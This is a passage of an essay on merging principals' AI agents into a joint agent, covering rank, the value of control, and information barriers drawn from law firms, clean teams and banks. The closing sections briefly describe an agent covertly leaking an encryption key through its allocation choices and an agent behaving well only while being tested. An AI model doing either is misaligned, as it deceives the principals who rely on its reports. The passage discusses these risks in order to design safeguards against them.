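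Exclusion also leaves a founder who is already ahead with a reason to stay out, because founders still consider rank when deciding whether to merge. Suppose Ana has 55 units on her own, Ben has 25, and α is 1 for both. Staying separate is worth 55 + 30 = 85 to Ana. A 58–42 split would give both of them more goods, but she would refuse it because it is worth only 58 + 16 = 74 to her. Both will join only if Ana's share is between 61.7 units, her minimum, and 68.3, the most Ben will accept. If neither cared about rank, both would accept any share for her between 55 and 75.

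A 65–35 split satisfies both founders because it keeps Ana's lead at 30 and gives each of them 10 more units. So they can leave rank out of the joint agent's goals as long as they account for it when they agree on the division. Ana might still ask for a guarantee, because a joint agent that ignores rank has no reason to preserve her lead if circumstances change.

### Sharing out rank

The joint agent could create or support several contests so that each founder can be first in something. Suppose being first in science is worth 10 units to Ana and being first in sport is worth 4, while Ben's values are the reverse. If they toss a coin for each title, each expects 7. If Ana takes science and Ben takes sport, each gets 10, and status then gives neither much reason to stay out of the merger. But if both care most about science, one of them still has to come second in it, and inventing titles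 that nobody values won't solve this.

The 109-country study offers some indirect support for this remedy. The link between income rank and life evaluation was about 80% weaker in the countries with the most civic engagement than in those with the least. Quispe-Torreblanca and colleagues suggest that where communities are strong, the status of the groups people belong to can matter more than their own rank. People there may have sources of standing besides income, though the study doesn't test whether creating new contests would have this effect.

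Another approach is to make the founders' shares harder to compare. The joint agent could provide more of the goods Frank called unobservable, such as insurance, and fewer visible goods, such as cars. The Norwegian evidence suggests that this would make the founder who is behind happier and the one who is ahead less happy. If Ana wants people to see that she is ahead, hiding the shares denies her part of what she wants and gives her a reason not to merge. It makes no difference to her if she wants to be ahead whether or not anyone knows.

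If there is only one first place and both founders want it, they can draw lots. An even chance suits founders who start in equal positions, but not a founder who is already ahead. If Ana's outside option is 55, Ben's is 25 and α is 1, Ana would turn down an even chance of getting all 100 units. They would both accept the lottery only if her chance of winning were between 61.7% and 68.3%, which is also the range of guaranteed shares for her that both would accept.

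A one-time lottery also leaves the loser permanently in second place, with a reason to try to undo the agreement. Under rotation, Ana could be first one year and Ben the next, so whoever is behind has a turn to look forward to. If Ana started ahead, she could have more of the turns. The joint agent can enforce the rotation if it controls whatever the rank depends on, such as an office or the best site. Rotation can't work when there is only one chance to be first, such as the first settlement of a region of space.

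## When principals want to decide for themselves

Even if Ana doesn't care whether Ben outranks her, she may refuse a merger that would give her 50 units instead of 40, because she wants to run her own affairs. Whether her refusal is reasonable depends on why she wants control.

She may want it as a means to other things. A joint agent might misjudge what she likes, fail to notice when her tastes change, or betray her if Ben's delegate was dishonest. These are good reasons to check the joint agent or keep a way to correct it, but they lose their force if the agent proves reliable.

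She may also value control for its own sake, and prefer making a decision herself to having someone else make it equally well. The merger then doesn't give her more of everything she wants, because it takes away control. Turning it down is no more irrational than turning down a better-paid job because the boss is domineering.

The two motives are hard to tell apart in ordinary life, because people who decide for themselves also tend to get what they want. Economists have tried to separate them in the laboratory.

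### Paying to keep control

Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, ran a two-part experiment. In the first part, a participant could make a risky decision herself or leave it to another participant, and she stated how good the other's decision had to be before she would hand it over. Her answer identified two gambles that she considered equally attractive, one with control and one without. In the second part, she put a price on the same two gambles with no control over either. If she valued the gamble she had previously controlled at 50 and the other at 58, she must have wanted 8 extra to give up the decision.

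*Decision Rights* (Neri and Rommeswinkel, 2018) reports that Bartling and colleagues found participants valued control for its own sake, and valued it more when the stakes were larger and when the two participants' interests were more closely aligned. Fear of betrayal does not easily explain the effect of alignment, because it should matter least when both people want the same thing.

In *The Control Premium*, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014) let people bet on either themselves or a partner to answer a quiz question correctly. The participants had already estimated how likely each answer was to be right, so the researchers could allow for overconfidence. Given these estimates, participants would have bet on themselves in 56.4% of cases if they had only wanted money, but they did so in 64.9%. On average, they were willing to give up 8% to 15% of their expected earnings to stay in control.

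People varied widely around this average. In the 2012 working paper, Owens and colleagues looked at 69 participants who seemed to have a consistent price for control. By a cautious count, 45 would pay nothing, 18 would pay something and 6 would pay to avoid control. The 18 would give up about $3, or roughly 38%, on a bet that earned $8 on average. When one bet looked more than 20 percentage points likelier to win, almost everyone chose it. Telling participants more about their partner's ability did not reduce the average person's premium, so the premium probably didn't come only from a dislike of the unknown.

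Neither experiment shows what people like about control. Neri and Rommeswinkel distinguish three possibilities. A person has freedom if her own preferences determine what happens to her, and power if they determine what happens to someone else. She experiences interference if someone else's preferences determine what happens to her.

They tested these with 244 students in Cologne. In a typical round, one of two cards was worth 75 points to a player and the other 25. The player bid for the right to pick a card. A random number set the price, and if the bid was too low, a second player picked instead. The second player didn't know which card the first one wanted, so the first player had an even chance of either and would earn 50 points on average. Picking the card themselves guaranteed 75, so the right to pick was worth 25 points to someone who cared only about average earnings. Players bid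 more than this. Even after the researchers allowed for each player's dislike of risk, the excess came to about 20% of the difference between the better and worse result.

In another version of the game, a successful bidder automatically received the better result. Winning therefore gave the bidder no freedom to choose and no power over the other player, and only kept that player from interfering. The excess was no smaller than before. Depending on the version of the game, a dislike of interference best explained the bids of 56% to 77% of players, and most of the others seemed to care only about money and risk.

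The separate test of interference had only 22 players, and confusion may explain some of the excess, since people often overbid in auctions where the price is not their own bid. Players also never learned what the other player wanted, which may have made power less enjoyable. If the result is right, it matters for mergers, because a joint agent lets Ben's preferences help determine what Ana gets, which exposes her to interference. She still has freedom in Neri and Rommeswinkel's sense, because her own preferences also help determine what she gets.

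### Handing decisions to AI

People's choices about AI suggest a similar reluctance. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people traded coloured chips in groups of three. In one game, an AI suggested offers. In another, it commented on offers the players had drafted, and in a third, players could let it act for them. 44% of players preferred the game with suggestions, and 19% preferred the one where the AI could act for them. Yet only the game where it could act for them significantly increased the groups' earnings. The AI was equally capable in all three games, but when players had the final say, they often changed or ignored its better offers.

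This doesn't prove that the players valued control for itself. They may have distrusted the AI, enjoyed trading, or not realized how much its offers would have earned them. *Delegating in the Age of AI* (Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf, 2025) addressed part of this problem with two experiments in which participants could delegate hiring and forecasting decisions to an AI or to another person. Participants delegated too little to both, even when told that both outperformed them, though they were more willing to delegate to the AI.

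A possible reason for that last finding is that an AI has no stake of its own in the decision, so delegating to it involves less interference. If so, Ana shouldn't expect to feel as relaxed about a joint agent as about an ordinary AI assistant, because the joint agent partly pursues what Ben wants.

In three experiments with 841 participants, *Beyond algorithm aversion* (2025) found that people weigh control against better results differently in financial and romantic matters. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) adds that people may value taking part in an activity apart from its result. For example, Ana might enjoy cooking for her friends and gain nothing from a joint agent that cooks better.

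### What a premium does to the merger

Suppose Ana and Ben each need the same percentage above their outside option of 40 to make up for losing control. An equal split of the 100 units gives each of them 50, which is 25% more than 40. They can therefore agree to merge only if the premium they need is 25% or less.

If the founders can divide the 100 units as they like, their premiums can differ and only the sum matters. If Ana's premium is 40% and Ben's is 10%, she needs 56 units and he needs 44, which adds up to exactly 100, so they can still merge. If the two premiums add up to more than 50%, no split will satisfy both.

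The average premium that Owens and colleagues found would not prevent the merger. Each founder needs 43.2 units at a premium of 8% and 46 at 15%, but the 15% premium shrinks the surplus from 20 to 8. The founders can also tolerate less risk from other problems, such as dishonesty. If a dishonest counterpart would take everything, Ana could accept a risk of 20% without a premium. With a premium of 15%, she needs (1 − r) × 50 to be at least 46, so she can accept a risk of only 8%.

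The participants with strong premiums are a better guide to which mergers would fail. Someone who needs 38% more wants about 55 units. If Ana needed that much and Ben had no premium, they could still merge, because 55 + 40 = 95. If both needed 55, they would need 110 in total and would stay separate. If founders were drawn at random from those 69 participants, about one pair in fifteen would stay separate for this reason.

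Neri and Rommeswinkel's figure is harder to apply because it is a percentage of the stake. If the joint agent might leave Ana with anything from 0 to 100 units, the stake is 100 and her premium is 20, so she needs 60. But if the agreement guarantees her between 45 and 55, the stake is 10, the premium is 2 and she needs only 42. Founders who dislike interference can therefore make a merger more acceptable by limiting what the joint agent can do to them.

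We also don't know how these numbers would change in a merger worth millions. Neri and Rommeswinkel's data don't show whether the premium is a fixed sum, which would hardly matter in a large merger, or grows with the stake. Bartling and colleagues' results suggest that it grows. The laboratory percentages are also probably too low for Ana's case, because she would be giving up control of her resources permanently, while a participant who delegates one decision in a laboratory gets her independence back an hour later.

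A principal can exaggerate her premium, just as she can exaggerate her outside option. The premium is usually harder to verify, because it doesn't appear in records such as bank statements.

### A right to one's own affairs

Perhaps Ana only wants the final say over matters that seem to be nobody else's business, such as what she reads. The economist Amartya Sen showed in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970) that if a joint agent gives at least two people this kind of say, the result can be an outcome that everyone likes less than another available one.

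His example involves one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel that was notorious for its sex scenes. Let Ana take the part of Sen's prude and Ben that of his less inhibited reader. Ana would like nobody to read the book, but she would rather read it herself than expose Ben to it. Ben would like to read it, but he would enjoy it even more if Ana had to. Sen used only rankings, but suppose the utilities are as follows:

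| | Ana's utility | Ben's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody reads the book | 2 | 0 |
| Ana reads it | 1 | 2 |
| Ben reads it | 0 | 1 |

Now try to rank the outcomes for the two of them together:

1. Whether Ana reads the book or nobody does is her own affair. She prefers that nobody does, so that outcome ranks above her reading it.
2. Whether Ben reads it or nobody does is his affair. He prefers to read it, so Ben reading it ranks above nobody reading it.
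3. Both of them prefer Ana reading it to Ben reading it, so unanimity puts Ana reading it above Ben reading it.

The ranking runs in a circle. Every outcome either overrides one person's choice about their own reading or leaves both worse off than they could be. Sen proved that any method of ranking options for a group will sometimes produce such a circle if it accepts all possible preferences, always respects unanimity, and gives at least two people the final say over one pair of options each.

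A joint agent that maximizes a weighted sum always respects unanimity, so in this example it has to override somebody. It makes Ana read the book if her weight is below two thirds, and keeps the book from Ben if her weight is higher. It never lets Ben read the book, although he would if he and Ana each decided for themselves.

The philosopher Allan Gibbard replied in 1974 that people can waive their rights. Ana has good reason to waive hers, since using it leads to Ben reading the book, the outcome she likes least. The two could sign a contract under which she reads it and he doesn't. Sen answered that somebody would have to check that she was reading and not just turning the pages, and that such policing would threaten liberty. He also doubted that people who care about liberty would want such a contract merely because both prefer its result.

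A full merger resembles that contract, except that it covers every subject at once and the joint agent enforces it. Founders who dislike this could leave preferences about each other's reading out of the joint goal, much as Harsanyi wanted to leave out envy and malice. The joint agent would then let Ben read the book. That respects both people's choices about their own lives, but it leads to an outcome that both like less than another available one. This conflict arises only because Ana and Ben care so much about each other's private lives, so two principals who don't can keep control of their own reading without giving anything up.

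### Peoples that want to govern themselves

Principals can also be towns, peoples or states, and philosophers disagree about why such groups should be allowed to govern themselves. In *National Self-Determination* (1990), Avishai Margalit and Joseph Raz justify self-government by its benefits. They focus on groups whose culture shapes much of their members' lives and sense of who they are. Members do badly if the group declines or if others despise it, and self-government can protect them from both. Margalit and Raz think the group should normally decide for itself whether it needs this protection, because its members understand its needs best.

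Andrew Altman and Christopher Wellman (2009), in *A Liberal Theory of International Justice*, hold that self-determination also matters apart from its benefits. In their view, any state that adequately protects human rights has a right to run its own affairs. Annexing such a state would wrong it, even if the new rulers protected everyone's rights just as well. A competent adult may likewise make her own choices even if somebody else would choose better for her.

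Suppose a large country offers to merge with a small one and can prove that every citizen of the small country would be richer, equally safe and just as free to practise their culture. On Margalit and Raz's account, the small country still has the right to refuse but no longer has a good reason to. On Altman and Wellman's account, wanting to remain self-governing can be a good enough reason.

Critics of the second view can ask what is good about self-government if no citizen is better off for it. Altman and Wellman answer that overruling a group that governs itself competently shows disrespect to its members. This is a good explanation of why forcing a merger on the small country would be wrong, but a weaker one of why the country should turn down a polite offer, since asking shows no disrespect. Explaining that requires the citizens to care about governing themselves, which again raises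 the question of how much they would give up for it.

Both theories allow a group to merge voluntarily, but a merger approved by 60% of the group also binds the other 40% and everyone born later, who never agreed to it. Altman and Wellman defend a right to secede for groups that could govern themselves adequately without ruining the state they leave. A merger in which both sides irreversibly hand over their resources removes that option. John Stuart Mill similarly argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that a person's freedom does not include selling herself into slavery, because she would be using it to give up all her future freedom. A merger that leaves Ana comfortable and mostly unhindered is nothing like slavery, but Mill's argument suggests that she should be more reluctant to sign if she can never leave.

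### Self-rule as one more goal

A defender of mergers might reply that self-rule is just one more thing Ana wants. The founders can add it to her utility function, and the joint agent will provide it in the right amount. Harsanyi's theorem allows this, because an outcome's description can include who made the decisions. Self-rule already entered the premium calculation this way.

The reply works if Ana is willing to trade control for other goods. Suppose the surplus of 20 comes from twenty decisions, each of which yields 1 unit more if the joint agent makes it. Ana values making four of them herself, such as where she lives, at 3 units each and doesn't care who makes the rest. She refuses a full merger because it would give her 50 − 12 = 38, less than the 40 she gets without it. If the joint agent leaves her those four decisions, the total falls to 96, and an even split gives her 48 without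 taking away any control she values.

However, an agent that maximizes a weighted sum will give up any goal in it for a large enough gain in the others. With equal weights, the joint agent would take over the decision about where Ana lives whenever Ben would gain more from this than she would lose. If she considers that decision her right, no finite value placed on keeping it expresses what she means. An infinite value would lead the joint agent to use all its resources for the slightest increase in her chance of keeping the decision. It would also violate the rationality condition that, for any option ranked between two others, some gamble between those two is exactly as good. The founders would do better to make her right a limit on what the joint agent may do, and let it maximize the weighted sum within that limit.

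The joint agent also can't give someone self-rule while keeping the power to take it back. Suppose it lets Ana choose her home but would step in if she chose badly. As long as she chooses well, it doesn't interfere, and she seems to be in charge. But Neri and Rommeswinkel count her as free only if she would have got a different result had she wanted something different. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues more generally that a person with a kindly master is still not free, because the master could interfere at any time. To satisfy Ana, the joint agent has to be unable to overrule her, even when it is sure she is making a mistake.

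How much power the joint agent must give up depends on what a principal wants. If she only dislikes interference from Ben, the joint agent could make certain decisions for her based only on her preferences. If she enjoys the activity, it can do the tedious parts and leave her the rest. Sometimes a little control may be enough. *Don't patronize me! An experiment on preferences for authorship* cites research by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in which people were unwilling to use algorithms that predicted far better than they did unless they could slightly adjust the results.

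A joint agent can't satisfy a founder who wants the final say over the shared resources, because Ben may want the same and only one of them can have it. It also can't satisfy a founder who objects to living under any agent that also serves somebody else. Offering her 60 or 90 units won't help, because she objects to the merger itself.

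## Merging in part behind information barriers

Ana may refuse to hand over all her resources but still be willing to let a joint agent buy electricity for her and Ben. In a partial merger, the founders pool some decisions and keep the rest for themselves. Their own delegates keep working, so each founder still has secrets that the other side could use. The joint agent needs some of these secrets to do its job, and the founders have to keep those secrets from reaching the other side's delegate.

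Firms have faced this problem for decades. They use information barriers, which are rules and technical limits that keep information in one part of an organization from reaching another.

### Screens between lawyers

Suppose a lawyer who has advised Ana joins the firm that is suing her on Ben's behalf. The usual rule treats what one lawyer knows as known to the whole firm, so the firm would have to drop the case. Since 2009, the American Bar Association's model rules have let it continue if it screens the newcomer:

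1. The firm keeps her out of the case entirely and gives her no share of the fee from it.
2. It promptly tells Ana in writing how the screen works and that a court may be able to review it.
3. It certifies that it has kept to the screen, at reasonable intervals if Ana asks and again when the screen ends.

Firms usually also lock the files and tell colleagues not to discuss the case with the newcomer. She knows Ana's secrets, so she can't work on the case, and her colleagues work on it without learning them. Ana, who has the most to lose, does much of the checking. If the screen fails, a court can remove the firm from the case, and the lawyer may face professional discipline. Each state writes its own version of the rules, and some versions are stricter.

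Judges are wary of information barriers set up for a single job. The accountancy firm KPMG had helped Prince Jefri Bolkiah of Brunei with a lawsuit and learned a great deal about his finances. It then agreed to help the Brunei Investment Agency investigate him, and set up a barrier between the staff on the two jobs. In December 1998, the House of Lords ordered KPMG to stop. The judges thought a barrier should be an established part of how a firm is organized, and they put the burden on KPMG to show that there was no real risk of a leak.

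A law firm can use a screen to keep a former client's secrets from the lawyers on a new client's case. But a firm can't use a screen to represent both sides of the same lawsuit, which is closer to what a joint agent does for Ana and Ben.

### Clean teams before a merger

Two rival companies that plan to merge are a better model for the founders. They need each other's data to estimate what they would save, but until the deal closes they are still competitors, and competition law forbids them to coordinate their prices. They often give the data to a clean team:

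1. Lawyers list the sensitive information, such as current prices, customers' terms and product plans.
2. Each company puts this information where only the clean team can read it. The team consists of outside consultants and lawyers, sometimes with employees who have no role in pricing or sales.
3. The team works out, for example, how much the merged company would save on raw materials.
4. Competition lawyers check that the team's report contains only totals and other summaries, and then pass it to the managers.
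5. If the deal fails, the team returns or destroys the data. Employees who served on it usually have to stay out of related sales and pricing jobs for an agreed period.

The companies' lawyers check compliance daily, and competition authorities step in afterwards if they suspect a breach. In 2018, the European Commission fined the telecoms company Altice €124.5 million for starting to control PT Portugal before it had permission to buy the company. The Commission objected partly because Altice had received detailed commercial information without any confidentiality agreement. Courts later reduced the fine slightly.

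### Foreign owners of American defence contractors

A company needs a security clearance to work on classified contracts for the US government. If a foreign company owns it, the government may grant the clearance only if the owner accepts limits on what it can know and decide.

The strictest common arrangement is a proxy agreement. The owner hands its voting rights to government-approved American citizens, who run the company. The owner still receives the profits and has a say in a few major decisions, such as selling the company. Under the looser special security agreement, the owner can put its own representatives on the board, but approved outside directors must outnumber them. The company may then need extra permission to see the most sensitive secrets, although the rules make an exception for owners from some allied countries.

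In both cases, a committee of cleared directors oversees security. The company controls visits from its owner, monitors communications between them and reports to the government each year. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency inspects the company and can suspend its clearance, which would threaten its classified business. Anyone who passes on classified information may also go to prison.

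A proxy agreement pools money while keeping each party's decisions and secrets separate. Ana and Ben could copy this by giving each other a share of their profits. If each owned 30% of the other's business, Ana would gain less from outbidding Ben for a site, because she would bear part of his loss. Neither would have to disclose any plans. However, each would keep only 70% of what their own work earned, and a profit share can't coordinate decisions that depend on combining what each of them knows.

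### Walls inside banks

A bank's lending department learns things about companies that investors would pay to know. *Does Information Flow Over the Walls within Large Banking Conglomerates?*, a research summary from Washington University's business school, gives revenue forecasts and acquisition plans as examples. The same bank may trade those companies' shares or advise others to buy them.

The United States bans banks with insured deposits from most trading on their own account. The European Union considered a ban but chose information barriers instead, often called ethical walls or Chinese walls. Under its rules, a bank may trade a borrower's shares while its loan officers hold inside information, if effective arrangements keep that information from the traders. Risk managers see information from both sides of the wall because they have to know the bank's total exposure to each company.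 The bank's compliance staff and the national regulator check the barriers. Under EU law, the maximum fine for a company that trades on inside information must be at least €15 million or 15% of its annual turnover.

Stock trades leave records, so researchers can test whether information barriers hold. Massa and Rehman (2008), in *Information flows within financial conglomerates*, studied mutual funds in the same group as a bank. After the bank made a loan, these funds bought far more of the borrower's shares than unaffiliated funds did. The shares then outperformed the funds' other holdings in the same industry by up to 1.6% per month. Most of this happened in funds located near the bank, which suggests that people passed the information to others they knew personally.

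Ivashina and Sun (2011), in *Institutional stock trading on loan market information*, used a more precise source of secrets. When a company renegotiates a large loan, it typically explains its finances to all its lenders in a private conference call. Investors that took part in such renegotiations later traded in the company's shares, and these trades outperformed both other managers' trades and the same investors' trades in other shares by about 5.4% a year. An earlier draft with the same title (Ivashina and Sun, 2007) put the figure at 8.8%. It describes the walls at these investors as "preemptive paper procedures", which are softer than the physical separation common in banks, so banks' walls might work better.

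### Evidence from German banks

The most detailed evidence comes from *Know Your Customer*, by Haselmann, Leuz and Schreiber (2026). They combined German loan records with about 168 million trades by 47 banks between 2012 and 2017, and examined how the banks traded before 39,994 corporate events such as profit warnings and takeovers. They counted a bank as having a lending relationship with a company if it was the company's largest lender or provided at least a quarter of its loans.

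A trade counted as suspicious if a bank bought before good news and sold afterwards, or did the reverse around bad news. A bank that traded at random would do this 25% of the time. Around unscheduled events that moved the share price by more than 2%, banks without a lending relationship traded this way about 26% of the time, and the rate for banks with one was about 6 percentage points higher. Trading in borrowers' shares earned a bank about €400,000 more per quarter for each relationship than trading in other shares. Relationship banks had 11 such borrowers on average, so the extra profit was over €4 million per bank per quarter.

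A bank that lends to carmakers may simply understand carmakers, so Haselmann and colleagues tested whether the advantage came from skill or inside information. The advantage disappeared when the lending relationship ended, although skill should last longer. It was about three times as large in the quarter after a new loan, for which the borrower had to explain its plans. They also looked at events, such as takeovers, that involved a borrower and a second company with no lending relationship to the bank. The bank was about 20 percentage points more likely to make a suspicious trade in the second company's shares around these events, but it had no advantage around that company's other news.

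The information may have crossed the wall through risk managers, without anyone passing on a secret directly. If a trader has bet against a borrower and the lending side hears good news, a risk manager might lower the trader's limit, and the trader can guess why. Consistent with this, banks tended to close such bets before good news came out. But some of the behaviour looks deliberate. Banks built up suspicious positions in borrowers' shares through many small trades. They also showed no advantage around events that moved the price by more than 10%, and almost all the insider trading cases in the German regulator's annual reports involved events of that size.

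Other traders seem to have noticed. When they could see they were trading with a company's main lender, they gave it prices that were worse by about 22% of the usual gap between buying and selling prices. Regulators were less able to notice, because one agency held the loan records, another held the trading records, and nobody had linked them for supervision. Founders who set up a barrier should let the same auditor see the records from both sides.

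Not all the evidence points to leaks. Haselmann and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Griffin, Shu and Topaloglu, which found little sign that investment banks' trading clients profited from the banks' work as advisers. Swedroe, in *Conflicts Of Interest In Banks*, reports research by Ferreira, Matos and Pires on mutual funds owned by banks. These funds tended to do worse than others. In the United States, where walls are compulsory, the gap was smaller and had no link with the researchers' measures of conflict with the lending business. The walls may partly explain this, though American funds differ from others in many other ways.

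### When the barrier holds but interests cross it

An information barrier can keep information out of a department without making that department independent. Lehar and Randl (2006), in *Chinese Walls in German Banks*, studied bank analysts' profit forecasts from 1994 to 2001. When the market underestimated the earnings of a company with close ties to the bank, the analysts published favourable and more accurate forecasts. When the market was too optimistic, they held back the bad news. This suggests that the analysts knew more than the market and used that knowledge in a way that protected the bank's relationship with its client.

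*Asset Management and Investment Banking (Digest Summary)* (Emory, 2013) summarizes a study of what such conflicts may cost customers. From 1990 to 2008, after adjusting for risk, funds owned by investment banks earned 0.46 percentage points a year less than funds owned by financial groups without a bank.

A joint agent that buys electricity for both founders could have the same problem if Ben's side pays for its upkeep or decides whether to renew it. It might favour Ben even without knowing any of Ana's secrets. The founders should therefore fund it jointly and give neither side the power to reward it alone.

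### What trades can't reveal

The bank studies give no direct measure of how often information crosses a wall. One can get a rough idea from the German figures by assuming that a trading desk with inside information always makes a suspicious trade and a desk without it does so 26% of the time. If information reached the desk in one case in twelve, the overall rate would be

1/12 × 100% + 11/12 × 26% ≈ 32%,

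which is about what the researchers found. But a desk that wanted to avoid attention would use its information only some of the time, so the true share of leaks could be much higher.

Many leaks would never show up in trading data. A trader who hears bad news may cancel a planned purchase. A loan officer may pass information to a colleague, who then uses it to negotiate a fee. The lack of an advantage around the largest price movements could mean that banks guard the biggest secrets better, or that traders know these are the cases regulators investigate.

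Rules also required all the German banks to have walls, so we can't tell from the results how much more would have leaked without them. We know even less about the other arrangements, because a lawyer who mentions a former client's weak point over lunch leaves no trading record, and outsiders mostly hear about failed screens and clean teams when a case reaches a court or a regulator.

### Choosing which decisions to pool

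For each decision, Ana and Ben can compare the gain from pooling it with the harm if the facts it requires get out. Suppose their surplus of 20 comes from four areas, and the harm is the loss to both of them together:

| Area | Gain from pooling | Harm if the facts leak |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 8 | 5 |
| Research | 6 | 10 |
| Security | 4 | 25 |
| Land | 2 | 30 |

Without a barrier, the facts are certain to leak, so only electricity is worth pooling and the founders gain 3. If a barrier fails one time in five, research is worth pooling too, and they expect to gain (8 − 1) + (6 − 2) = 11. If it fails 8% of the time, roughly the rate in the calculation for German banks, security is worth pooling as well, and they expect to gain 14.8. They should still buy land separately, because the expected harm of 2.4 exceeds the gain of 2. Even with this fairly good barrier, they lose about a quarter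 of the surplus they would have if leaks were impossible.

The founders also have to consider the areas together. If research and security depend on the same secret, disclosing it to pool one means that pooling the other reveals less. But facts from a harmless area can reveal secrets in a sensitive one. If Ana's delegate orders a large electricity supply for the north, Ben's can guess where she plans to buy land.

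Making a merger smaller doesn't let an agent accept a higher risk of a dishonest partner if the possible gain and loss shrink in proportion. In a full merger, Ana stood to gain 10 or lose 40, so she could accept a risk of up to 20% that her partner was dishonest. If she pools a quarter of her resources and stands to gain 2.5 or lose 10, her limit is still 20%. She does better to start with decisions where the possible gain is large relative to the possible loss. If buying electricity together would gain her 4 or lose her 8, she could accept a risk of up to one third.

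### What should cross the barrier

Clean teams pass on summaries instead of data, and a very short summary can be enough. Suppose the joint agent decides each day whether Ana or Ben may use a shared machine. The machine's value to each of them is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 12 units, independently of its value to the other.

- If the delegates reveal nothing, the joint agent has to guess, and the machine produces 6 on average.
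- If they reveal the exact values, it produces 8.
- If each says only whether the value is above or below 6, it produces 7.5.
- If each says which quarter of the range the value falls in, it produces almost 7.9.

One yes or no from each side therefore secures three quarters of the benefit of full disclosure.

But the delegates still work for different principals, so each would like to say "above" every day. The joint agent can let each say it on only half the days. Ana's delegate then wastes a turn if it exaggerates on a day when she hardly needs the machine. The economists Matthew Jackson and Hugo Sonnenschein showed in 2007 that this kind of limit comes close to the best possible result when there are many similar decisions.

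Even short messages can carry secrets if the sender can choose them freely. A joint agent that knew Ana's 128-bit encryption key and secretly favoured Ben could reveal the key to him in 128 days by giving him the machine on days when the next bit is 1 and withholding it when the bit is 0. The founders can prevent this by letting a simple program they have both checked assign the machine according to the delegates' reports.

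They also need to watch for leaks through whatever sits above the barrier. If a joint agent manages a common reserve and suddenly cuts Ben's spending limit, his delegate may infer that Ana is in trouble, as the German traders may have done. Changing the limits only on fixed dates would make such inferences harder, but the reserve would respond more slowly to real emergencies.

### Rules, copies and erasure

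The simplest barrier is a rule that the agent holding both founders' secrets must not use Ana's secrets for Ben. This loses the least information, but it works only if the agent obeys, and the language models that Li and Shi tested often leaked secrets they were explicitly told to keep.

The founders can get stronger protection by running a separate copy of the same model for each pooled area, with its own memory and only the files it needs. The copy that buys electricity can't reveal Ana's research plans because it has no access to them. But no copy can detect connections between areas, so the one that plans research may choose a design that needs more power than the one that buys electricity has ordered. The founders also have to control shared storage and tools, where copies could leave messages for each other.

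Some decisions require an agent that sees both sides' secrets. For these, the founders can use a temporary copy that reads the files, picks an answer from a short list and is then erased. The copy serves the same purpose as a clean team but avoids its main weakness, that people can't forget what they have read. Erasing the copy isn't enough, though, if the secrets survive in logs or backups, or if somebody has used them to train another model. Erasure also removes what the copy learned, so the next copy may repeat its mistakes.

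Ana and Ben could combine these methods by giving routine work to separate copies and using temporary copies for the few decisions that need all the information. Rules would then matter mainly for information that an agent must keep, such as how much electricity each founder used last month.

### What software makes easier and harder

Haselmann and colleagues could only infer leaks by comparing banks, because nobody can rerun a trader's week without the loan officer's news. The founders can run almost exactly that test on software. They run the copy that buys electricity twice, with the same inputs and random numbers, but in the second run they replace Ana's research plans elsewhere in the system with invented ones. If the electricity orders differ, her plans have influenced them. Computer scientists call a system noninterfering if changing a secret never changes what the other side can see.

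If a leak affected 8% of decisions, the chance that 50 independent reruns would all miss it is less than 2%. The founders can use this test only on decisions that the secret should not influence. Ana's plans are supposed to affect the joint research budget, so a change in that budget would not by itself show a leak. The founders also have to think of the right secret to change, and an agent that recognized the test could behave well until it ended.

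Copying makes some breaches worse. A lawyer who takes a client's secrets to another firm can reveal only what she remembers and is willing to tell. But if Ben obtains a copy of a joint agent along with its memory, he has every file it has kept, and he can question the copy as often as he likes without Ana knowing.

Firms also rely on fear of punishment, which may not work on an agent that has no career or licence to lose. The founders would have to penalize the principal who benefits instead. Suppose Ben could gain 6 units by using Ana's research secrets, and an audit would detect this half the time. A deposit of more than 12 units that he forfeits if caught would make cheating unprofitable. But if his gain could also be due to luck, the auditor has to decide how much evidence of cheating is enough, and Ben may hesitate to risk his deposit on that judgement.
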